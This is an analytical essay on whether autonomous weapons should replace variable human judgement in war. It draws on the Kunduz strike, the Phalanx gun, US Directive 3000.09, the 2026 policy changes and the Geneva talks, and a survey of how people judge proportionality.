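# Predictability and moral judgement in military machines: should weapons avoid the variability of human decisions?

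## What is the dispute about predictable machines and human judgement?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most navies have used such weapons against incoming missiles for decades, and the war between Russia and Ukraine has brought various newer ones into the field, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article on the law of armed conflict. Officers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how far these weapons should take over decisions that soldiers now make. Part of the disagreement concerns the variability of human decisions, since people facing the same situation in war decide differently. Some argue that machines should replace them because a machine responds the same way every time, without anger, fear or moral reflection. Critics answer that a weapon can be perfectly consistent and still be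 unable to tell a fighter from a civilian.

A German officer's decision in northern Afghanistan in 2009 illustrates the kind of difference at issue. On 3 September insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River about seven kilometres from a German-commanded base. The insurgents enlisted nearby villagers to siphon off the fuel. Video from an aircraft showed numerous people around the tankers, and an informant repeatedly told the base that only insurgents were there. Two American F-15s arrived shortly after 1 a.m., and their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd. The base commander, Colonel K. in the court papers, refused and ordered an attack. At 1.49 a.m. the aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs. The dead included two brothers aged 12 and 8. Nobody has established the full number, but Germany later paid the families of 91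 people. These facts come from *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, Rešlová's excerpt of a 2021 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights.

Two competent soldiers could reach different decisions here, and in a sense the colonel and the pilots did. Germany's Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal case in April 2010, finding that Colonel K. had believed, with good grounds, that no civilians were present, and that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military gain. A low pass might have cleared the sandbank without killing anyone, but the prosecutor noted that a warning could also have defeated the lawful aim of killing the Taliban fighters. The pilots recommended a heavier bomb and the colonel chose the smallest available, so the pilots were not simply the more cautious party.

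### The terms of the dispute

Variability means differences between decisions made on the same facts, whether by two soldiers or by one soldier on two different nights. Kunduz is an imperfect example because the colonel and the pilots may have differed partly because of what each knew. The colonel was questioning an informant through one of his captains, while the pilots had their own view from the air.

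The words "deterministic", "predictable" and "reliable" are easily confused when applied to machines. A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for exactly the same input and internal state. It is predictable if the people who use it can foresee what it will do in the conditions of its use. A deterministic program may still be unpredictable in situations its users never imagined. A system is reliable if it performs its intended function at a known, acceptable rate of failure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, values predictability and reliability because they connect a person's intention with the outcome of an attack. But the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) warns that the two "do not necessarily resolve ethical questions". Even if a weapon struck enemy combatants predictably and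 reliably, people could still object to how the decision to kill them was made.

Moral judgement means weighing the morally relevant features of a particular case, including those no rule anticipated, and acting on them. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, is narrower. It means telling lawful targets from protected people and objects, and attacking only the lawful targets. Protected people include civilians, as well as enemy soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves.

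Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where, how and against whom its members may use force. They can be stricter than the law of war, so a soldier can obey the law and still breach them. The German prosecutor regarded the rules of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan as a self-imposed restriction that, for the sake of a long-term political settlement, gave civilians more protection than international law required. He therefore treated any breach of them as irrelevant to whether the Kunduz strike was lawful.

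The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is close to the one Heyns (2013) adopted in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the United Nations Human Rights Council. He noted that both the US Department of Defense and the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch endorsed it. "Autonomous" here does not imply anything like free will. The user gives the weapon a technical description of a target, such as a type of armoured vehicle, and an area and period in which to operate. As the ICRC pointed out, the user then does not know exactly which vehicle the weapon will attack, or where or when.

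### The argument for machines

The case for replacing people runs as follows:

1. A machine responds in the same way whenever it receives the same input.
2. A machine lacks the moral judgement that leads people to respond differently to the same situation.
3. Commanders need behaviour that they can foresee.
4. Therefore machines should replace people in war wherever they can do the work.

*Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of military machines in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a fuller case for such machines, based on the failings of human soldiers.

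The most ambitious philosophical defence is MacIntosh's *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016). He argues that the rule of law exists so that people can live under principles applied impartially, and that human officials always fall short of this because they are partial, weak-willed and prone to exhaustion. Robots, he writes, could be "unbiased and tireless engines of legal purpose". He gives the example of a government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its ally will use the weapons for revenge. Autonomous weapons programmed by the government itself might fight without carrying out reprisals, and so interrupt the cycle of revenge.

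The three premises do not establish the conclusion on their own. A weapon that always bombs a crowded sandbank is as consistent as one that always flies low over it, and the premises give no reason to prefer either. A defender has to add that the designers will choose the response well. MacIntosh adds this, arguing that programmers can work away from the urgency of battle, with colleagues checking the work and overseers and interest groups examining it for bias. That is a fallible reason to trust their choice, and it depends more on how well they deliberate than on how consistently the weapon then behaves. He would even accept an automated judge that picked at random among the legally defensible readings of a case. He values freedom from bias, which a machine could have without always giving the same verdict on the same case.

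The second premise also attributes differences between people's decisions to moral judgement, though fatigue, fear, training and unequal information could produce them too. If most of the variability comes from these other sources, a machine might remove it without anyone having to regard the absence of moral judgement as an advantage.

### The counterargument

Critics begin from what soldiers' orders require:

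1. Rules of engagement require soldiers to discriminate between lawful targets and protected people.
2. Discrimination depends on judging particular cases.
3. Consistent behaviour does not supply that judgement.
4. Therefore consistency is not a sufficient reason to put a machine in a soldier's place.

Landmines are the clearest support for the third premise. A mine responds to pressure the same way whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The ICRC compared the newer weapons to mines for a related reason: the people who lay mines may know where the mines are, but not who will set them off.

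Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, described an incident relevant to the second premise when he spoke to Sierra on *Robots That Kill*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. His reconnaissance unit was near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan when it saw a man approaching who might have been a goat herder or a fighter. Scharre moved to where he could watch the man unseen, and shoot him if necessary. He heard the man talking, perhaps to his goats, perhaps over a radio. Then the man began to sing. That seemed an odd way to report a patrol's position, and after a few more minutes Scharre left. A list of target features is unlikely to include singing, but it mattered to Scharre because he was already wondering whether the man was talking to his goats or reporting over a radio.

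Scharre thought machines could probably learn to tell more reliably than people whether someone is holding a rifle or a rake, a question that has a correct answer. Identifying the rifle does not settle whether to shoot, since the person holding it may be a friendly soldier or a civilian guarding his land.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* challenges the second premise more directly. It argues that the law governs how people use weapons. Between uniformed armies, much of discrimination consists of recognising objects such as tanks, and a commander can keep a limited weapon away from places where it might mistake civilian bulldozers for targets. The commander therefore judges the particulars before launch. This argument is strong for a weapon that targets armoured vehicles in open country, but much weaker where fighters dress like civilians. At Kunduz, for example, the prosecutor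 accepted that clothing could not have helped the pilots tell Taliban from villagers.

### One absence, two valuations

Defenders and critics of these weapons can agree that machines lack moral judgement. Heyns, a critic, granted most of what the defenders say about this lack. He wrote that robots would typically not act out of revenge, panic, spite or fear, and that a robot could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot at once. But he added that robots would also lack common sense, compassion and an understanding of the intentions behind people's actions.

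Whether a machine's lack of variability is a merit or a defect depends on why soldiers decide differently. Suppose two soldiers had watched the singing man, and one had fired while the other waited. If the first fired out of fear, a machine without fear removes an error. But if the second waited because he understood the song, a machine that cannot understand it lacks what kept the man alive. Headquarters would see only that two soldiers acted differently in the same situation, so counting how often soldiers disagree cannot show whether removing the variability is good or bad.

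MacIntosh traces a similar division to two conceptions of law. On what he calls the rote conception, law is the literal and unbiased application of unambiguous rules, so two officials who decide the same case differently cannot both have applied it properly. On the deliberation conception, the rules are inherently ambiguous and people work out how to apply them by argument, so some disagreement is part of how law operates. He expects machines to manage well enough on either conception. But he concedes that knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and that a robot that obeyed blindly would show that it had not fully understood the law. Although he defends such machines, he does not regard their lack of moral judgement as purely a merit, and he hopes they will eventually acquire enough moral judgement for the tasks people give them.

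### Heyns's objection

In April 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, asked states to impose national moratoria on aspects of autonomous weapons. In his report, he doubted that a robot could distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes, though he allowed that a system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law. He also disputed the defenders' premise that such machines are predictable. He argued that autonomous systems operate in open and changing surroundings, so their actions, like those of humans, "may ultimately be unpredictable".

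His deeper objection is that it might be inherently wrong to let such weapons decide whom to kill, even if they could comply with the law and would save lives on average. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify their use. This rests on the belief that a human being must make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. Delegating the decision rules out deliberation even when there is time for it. When he presented the report in Geneva, he said that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*).

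Kunduz casts doubt on the hope that reflection will protect civilians. The colonel had close to forty minutes between the arrival of the F-15s and the bombs, and had the informant questioned at least seven times that night, yet the two boys still died. Heyns can reply that his objection of principle never depended on humans getting better results, and that it covers enemy fighters as well as civilians. But then he must explain why people should accept being killed by a less accurate human for the sake of that principle. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, disputes arguments of this kind, which he finds central to nearly every critique of the weapons. Pointing out that a machine is not human settles little until the critic says which human quality matters and why.

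### Which premises are empirical, conceptual or moral

Evidence can settle only some of these claims.

| Claim | Kind | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines respond the same way to the same input | Empirical | The design and testing of a given system |
| Machines lack moral judgement | Conceptual, then empirical | An account of what such judgement is, then evidence about machines |
| Moral judgement is what makes people differ | Empirical | Studies of how soldiers decide |
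| Commanders need behaviour they can foresee | Empirical and moral | Military experience; views about responsibility |
| Rules of engagement require discrimination | Empirical | The texts of orders and treaties |
| Discrimination depends on judging particular cases | Conceptual and empirical | The meaning of the legal rule; how often targets are unmistakable |
| Consistency does not supply judgement | Conceptual | A single counterexample, such as the landmine |
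| A human being should take each decision to kill | Moral | Argument about what attackers owe the people they attack |

The conclusion that machines should replace people is also a moral one, because test data cannot establish it without some view about which failures are worse than others. Claims that are both empirical and moral cause most of the confusion. An engineer who hears that discrimination between combatants and civilians requires judgement may take this as a forecast about sensors and offer to prove it wrong, when the speaker meant that the rule itself calls for judgement. The commander's need for foreseeable behaviour instead combines two concerns. Commanders need it to coordinate a force and keep it from shooting its own side, but also because a commander who could not have foreseen what a weapon would do is badly placed to answer for it.

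## Why do armed forces want predictable weapons?

The thousands of people in an army mostly cannot see one another, so each acts on what they expect the others to do. Commanders want weapons to behave as expected too. They have several reasons, which do not all call for the same kind of machine.

### What commanders use predictability for

The most obvious reason is coordination. Infantry who attack behind an artillery barrage walk towards ground where their own side's shells are still landing. The gunners stop or shift their fire at an agreed minute, and the infantry time their advance by it. Gunners who fire for two minutes too long kill their own infantry, while stopping two minutes early gives the defenders time to get back to their weapons. In larger operations, small failures add up. Suppose a plan needs five units in position at dawn, and each manages this nine times in ten, independently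 of the others. All five will be there only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A commander who knows that figure can hold a sixth unit in reserve, but one who doesn't know how often units fail, or in what way, cannot plan around the failures.

Friendly fire is partly a failure of coordination, and the need to identify friendly forces makes coordination harder. Aircraft return to base along agreed routes at agreed heights, and their transponders send coded replies to friendly radars. A pilot who strays from the route may look like an attacker to an air-defence crew with half a minute to decide. The pilot and the crew therefore rely on each other to act predictably, the pilot by flying as agreed and the crew by holding its fire. Automation does not remove the problem. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft from their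 own coalition.

Governments also want to control escalation. When two rival navies patrol the same disputed waters, each treats a shot from the other as a decision by the other's government, so an unintended shot can start a fight that neither government wanted. Consistency alone gives little protection against this. A gun that always returns fire is predictable, but it would turn one sailor's accidental shot into an exchange, whereas a captain who suspects an accident can choose not to respond. To control escalation, a government needs weapons that people can hold back, even if those weapons respond less uniformly.

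Testers use trials to infer how a weapon will behave in battle. If they run 300 varied trials and see no mistaken attack, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of mistaken attacks is below about 1 per cent, provided that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Repeating one identical trial 300 times on a deterministic weapon would teach them far less, because every run would give the same result. Testers therefore need behaviour that carries over from tested cases to untested ones, and gain little from a weapon that only behaves the same way in identical conditions.

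Lawyers who review a weapon before a force adopts it depend on the same inference, because they cannot judge whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully until someone tells them what it will do. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to carry out such reviews. The United States did not join, but its own rules require them. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum under which lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. In the memorandum he also barred the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and told commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using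 the system. Ten days may be enough to review a weapon whose behaviour testers already understand well, but if a weapon behaves differently in each new setting, nobody could tell the lawyers what they were approving.

The last reason is that commanders have to answer for the attacks they order. An officer who launches a weapon with no idea of what it will hit is still to blame, because launching it was reckless. But while the officer can explain why the risk seemed worth taking, only an officer who chose the target can explain why the weapon struck one house and not the one beside it.

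All of these reasons concern what a weapon's own side can foresee, and commanders do not want the enemy to foresee it too. An opponent who learns that a weapon attacks anything with a certain shape or heat signature will build decoys that match it, or park real vehicles under something that hides it. A weapon that varied its approach route could be harder to defeat and still reach only the targets its users expected. A weapon can therefore be predictable in the way armed forces want even if its behaviour varies a good deal from one moment to the next.

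Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, argues that armed forces have every incentive to make their weapons reliable. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," he told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, because unreliable weapons endanger the people who use them. The argument is convincing for failures that hurt the user, such as a missile that turns back towards its launcher, but less convincing for a weapon that works well against enemy vehicles and occasionally mistakes a farmer's lorry for one. The crew survives that error and may never learn of it, so the law and military orders have to protect the farmer.

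### Drill, orders and weapons control statuses

Armed forces were reducing variation among soldiers long before anyone proposed to replace them with machines. Drill is the oldest method. Soldiers rehearse a response, such as what each of them does when ambushed, until they can carry it out while frightened and tired. Drill is meant to make the response depend less on which soldiers are present and how they feel. It suits situations that recur in much the same form and leave no time for thought.

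Rules of engagement also reduce variation, by ruling out some of the choices a soldier might make. Soldiers ordered not to fire into a village unless someone is shooting from it must still decide what to do when someone is, so two soldiers can both obey the order and act differently.

Air-defence units have a particularly compact set of orders, which US manuals call weapons control statuses. A higher headquarters sets the status and can change it within minutes by radio. Each status determines when a crew may fire:

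| Status | When the crew may fire | May it fire at an aircraft it cannot identify? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | No, apart from those exceptions |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets it recognises as hostile | No, except in self-defence |
| Weapons free | At any target it does not positively recognise as friendly | Yes |

The statuses differ in which mistake they make more likely. Under "tight", a crew that cannot identify an aircraft lets it through, so an attacker can reach its target. Under "free", the crew may shoot, which can kill a friendly pilot or a planeload of passengers. Headquarters chooses between these dangers for the whole force, using information that a single crew lacks, such as whether any friendly aircraft are in the area.

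All three statuses grant permission. A crew under "weapons free" may fire at an unidentified aircraft but does not have to, and an uneasy crew can wait another ten seconds. If engineers build the same rule into an automatic weapon, it fires whenever the rule permits. The machine would follow the rule more uniformly than any crew, so it would also shoot in the cases where some crews would have waited.

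### Mission command

Another strand of military doctrine, which the US Army calls mission command, deliberately leaves room for subordinates to make different decisions. It goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and many NATO forces teach some version of it. A commander tells subordinates what they must achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves them to work out how. Commanders work this way because radios fail, plans go wrong once the enemy responds, and a lieutenant on the spot knows things that the general does not.

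Suppose a commander orders two lieutenants to keep the enemy from crossing two similar rivers before nightfall. One blows up the bridge over the first river. The other leaves the second bridge standing because refugees are still using it, and ambushes the enemy on the approach road. Their actions differ, but the commander can still foresee that no enemy unit will cross before dark, which is what matters to the plan. If the order was meant to protect those refugees, the second lieutenant served it better, and a rule requiring both to destroy their bridges would have made their actions more uniform but the result worse.

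An army can use both mission command and weapons control statuses because headquarters is better informed in some situations and the people on the spot are better informed in others. An air-defence headquarters often has a better picture of the sky than any single battery, so it makes sense for headquarters to narrow the battery's choices. An infantry patrol often knows more about the man on the path in front of it than anyone at headquarters. Forces tend to accept variation where the person on the spot knows more, and to suppress it where that person knows less or has no time.

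Commanders need to foresee results, but they have often managed this by choosing and training people whose judgement they trust, without prescribing each action. This weakens the argument that the need for predictability favours machines. A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that a commander could delegate to a machine in the same way, by giving it a purpose and some limits, but mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose well enough to notice when an order no longer serves it. A machine that has only a target description and a search area cannot do this, however reliably it applies them.

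### A ship's gun that follows rules

The Phalanx, a gun that has defended warships against missiles since the early 1980s, is the standard example of an autonomous weapon that armed forces trust. Its radar searches for approaching objects, and a computer checks whether an object's speed and course match those of a threat to the ship. If they do, the gun fires until the threat is gone, while a second radar tracks the object and the shells so that the computer can correct the aim. An operator can set the gun to do all this without further approval.

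That mode exists because missiles arrive so quickly. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in less than seven seconds, and several may arrive together. Horowitz told Schneider that an operator facing too many incoming missiles can switch on the algorithm and let it pick and hit them. He called such systems "essentially deterministic, good old-fashioned AI", meaning software that follows rules its programmers wrote. He said that about 40 armed forces have used autonomous weapons since that period.

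Fixed rules work for the Phalanx largely because the gun is on a warship, and very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. The crew also knows when the gun is switched on and what is nearby. The designers could anticipate most of what the radar would detect. The gun's success is not evidence that similar rules would work in a town, where harmless people walk, drive and carry things in the same way as people who pose a threat.

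Horowitz then described weapons whose rules are less certain to suit the setting. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a lawful target can launch a missile that flies some distance, switches on its own seeker and homes in on a radar. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar it finds may be on the roof of a school. A newer type would circle over an area while an image classifier, software trained on labelled pictures, compares the camera's images with Russian tanks. The classifier could also be deterministic, but no programmer has written out what it treats as a tank.

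In Ukraine, armed forces have accepted some loss of control in return for weapons that still work when jammed. Russian jamming kept cutting the radio link between Ukrainian pilots and their attack drones, so some drones can now fly the last kilometre and hit a target from a stored list without the pilot. Commanders also cannot plan around a drone that crashes whenever the enemy jams it. They are choosing between a weapon that often fails and one that succeeds more often but occasionally hits something the pilot would have spared.

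### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The most detailed public attempt to turn these military wants into rules is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes mines.

The department wants enough test evidence to be confident that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This standard is close to the predictability users need, since it covers what people anticipate and conditions in which an enemy is trying to disrupt the weapon. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and which nobody designed. Before fielding, they must also show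 that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something nobody intended. After fielding, every software change leads to further testing, and the responsible service must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more. The demands for testing and quick reprogramming conflict somewhat, because each quick correction produces a weapon that differs from the one the testers examined.

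The department accepts some risk of failure. It defines a failure as almost anything that stops a weapon from performing as intended, including jamming, decoys, coding errors, human mistakes and unexpected situations in battle. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. The directive gives no figure for the acceptable level, so senior officials and testers have to set one for each weapon, and they may accept more risk when the military need is greater.

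A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and a geographical area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. These limits reduce the number of things the machine can encounter, though they do not make it better at recognising targets. A drone that hunts armoured vehicles for twenty minutes over a stretch of desert can make fewer kinds of mistake than the same drone hunting for two days over a province.

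In its best-known phrase, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, this means that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own. Many readers wrongly think that a person must approve each shot. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The appropriate level of judgement can be high in one case and very low in another. With the Phalanx, the only useful judgement a person can make may be when to switch the gun on.

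Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The department exempts some weapons from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The exemption closely fits the Phalanx, and it shows that the department thinks predictability is easiest to secure when a weapon defends a known place, targets machines, and has an operator who can stop it firing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when testers have had the least time with a new weapon.

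### The revisions of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), so the deadline fell in early September. No revised directive has appeared in public reporting, though one may exist.

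The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which gives some idea of what an update has to respect. It defines all four terms, but not predictability. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. The omission matters because a system could meet all four standards in testing and still leave its operators unable to foresee which of several vehicles it will attack. Operators who can monitor and correct such a weapon may be able to compensate, but only if they have time to step in.

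The Pentagon had already approved new doctrine on how US forces choose their targets in April 2026, without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg News report that NDTV carried in June. The doctrine describes a move from the earlier practice, in which a human initiates actions, to future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Those words appear in a chapter on the future, so they are an expectation and do not authorise any particular weapon.

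The same document warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says automation does not replace human thinking, and it keeps commanders responsible for effects and for obeying the law of war. It also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas that need clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply those guidelines. Some targeting specialists told Bloomberg that more automation might reduce mistakes, for instance if software checked every proposed target against public maps and flagged anything odd for a person to examine. Consistency is useful for that job because the software would check the four-hundredth target as thoroughly as the first, and a person would still decide what to do about the result.

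Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The statement is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, unless the official did not count such older software as AI or did not regard its shots as critical decisions. It also goes further than Directive 3000.09, which allows weapons to operate with no human in the loop once someone has deployed them. The statement may well describe current practice with newer AI accurately, but it does not bind anyone in the way that an order or a treaty would, and the doctrine anticipates that the practice will change.

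### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute early in 2026 raised the question of whether current AI models are reliable enough to control weapons. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, and that Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

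According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, Anthropic's position was that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The objection about reliability is empirical, and better models could in principle remove it. The demand for a human decision might rest on the same doubt, or it might apply even if the models improved.

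The Pentagon's main reported argument was that a supplier should not restrict uses that the law allows. That argument concerns who decides how the models are used and leaves open whether they are good at the task. The Pentagon later said that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which suggests that it was not relying on Anthropic's models to do so. Horowitz thought Anthropic was "probably correct about the limits of large language models" in autonomous weapons, and told Schneider that the Pentagon was neither using them that way nor talking about doing so.

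The two sides may have disagreed less about reliability than the severity of the dispute suggests, although Horowitz criticised Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows what it covers. It could include both a narrow classifier that looks for one model of tank and a general-purpose language model that chooses among targets in a city. Testers could learn little about the classifier from evidence that the language model is unreliable, so they would have to assess each weapon for the task its users give it.

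### The Red Cross proposal and the talks in Geneva

Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argues that attackers find it hard to comply with the rules that protect civilians when it is difficult to predict and limit what such weapons do, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Because the proposed ban concerns a weapon's effects, it would still cover a deterministic weapon if its users could not tell what it would hit, but might allow one with some randomness in its flight path.

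States have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts does most of the work, and in a 2023 report it agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. That approach resembles the American directive more than the ICRC's ban, since it manages unpredictability by restricting how people use a weapon. The experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

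The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November, after all-night talks. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this "a significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It again urged them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

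*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had jointly proposed formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the proposal, and it failed. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

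Opponents of a treaty also want predictable weapons for their own forces, and the American directive already requires much of the testing that a ban would. The disagreement is over who decides whether a weapon is predictable enough. Under the directive, the department that wants the weapon sets the acceptable level of failure and can waive its own senior review. Governments would probably argue about individual weapons under either system, but only a treaty would give them a legal rule they could cite against the department's judgement. A treaty would still need a threshold, and "sufficiently" predictable is no more precise than "acceptable levels" of failure.

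The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, however predictable they are. Under US policy, such a weapon could go to the full senior review and be approved.

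## How much do human decisions to use force vary?

Those who argue for machines assume that people differ a good deal over when to use force, and that these differences do harm. Evidence on either point is hard to get, because two commanders seldom face the same situation in a real war and nobody can rerun a battle with another officer in charge. But researchers can present the same imaginary attack to many people, and occasionally two officers have watched the same real event and judged it differently.

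### How many civilian deaths are too many?

The proportionality rule in the law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how far people agree when they apply this rule. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Three of the researchers, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, give the scenarios and detailed results in a Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019).

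Participants read about a country defending itself against an invader that wants to annex part of its territory. After two weeks, both sides have lost many soldiers and civilians. In one scenario, the defenders can bomb the invader's general headquarters, which would badly damage its ability to run the war. In the other, they can bomb a fairly small air base, although the invader has two more. Both targets are next to a densely populated area, and the chance to attack will probably be gone tomorrow. The researchers told participants that no less harmful method would achieve the same result.

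Everyone read both scenarios, in random order. Those who accepted the target as legitimate were then asked how many civilian deaths would be permissible. They could name a maximum, or answer that the attack was allowed only if it endangered no civilians, that it was allowed almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or that they could not give a reasoned answer. The table shows the answers of those who named a maximum. Each range covers the middle half of a group's answers, with a quarter below it and a quarter above.

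| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

The middle half of the academics' answers ranged from 50 to 500 expected deaths as the point at which they would call off the attack on the headquarters. The averages are nearly useless because a few people gave enormous numbers. The officers' average for the headquarters was 11,448, and a single answer of a million would account for most of that. Only 66 academics, 99 officers and 196 members of the public named a number for the headquarters, so the table describes a minority of each group.

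Nobody knows the correct number, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. Instead, they checked whether the judgements responded to relevant factors, resisted irrelevant ones, and agreed with one another, as one would expect of reliable judgements.

People who understand the rule should accept more deaths for a more valuable target. On average the academics and officers did, but the public did not do so consistently. People should also ignore irrelevant details. To test this, the researchers varied the order of the scenarios, described the attack as past or future, and gave some participants a figure of 30 deaths to see whether it would pull their answers towards it. They report that such details swayed the academics and the public but not the officers. The statistical evidence for this is weak, and the finding may not hold up in a larger sample.

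The main test was agreement within each group, which the researchers measured by dividing the width of the middle half of the answers by the median. They regarded a result of 1 or less as reasonable agreement, a threshold they chose themselves, and no group met it. Academics from outside the United States came closest, at 1.15 for the headquarters, while American officers scored 5.43 for the same target. Americans in both professions tended to accept more deaths than their foreign counterparts and to disagree more among themselves. Neither an academic's discipline nor an officer's experience of combat made a substantial difference.

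Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the problem as finding a multiplier that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

Commanders would probably differ less in practice than the experiment suggests. Officers rarely have to name a maximum from scratch. They usually judge a particular plan, with a lawyer and a casualty estimate at hand, and they know much more about the target. The jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer, in a comment printed with the Hebrew report, attributed part of the disagreement to differing estimates of what bombing the headquarters would achieve, and the rest to the vagueness of the rule and to conflicting moral intuitions. Better information could reduce only the first part.

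Each participant also judged each target only once, so the results don't separate disagreement between people from a person's own inconsistency. Someone who answered 50 on Monday might have answered 150 on Friday. To measure that inconsistency, the researchers would have had to ask the same people again some weeks later.

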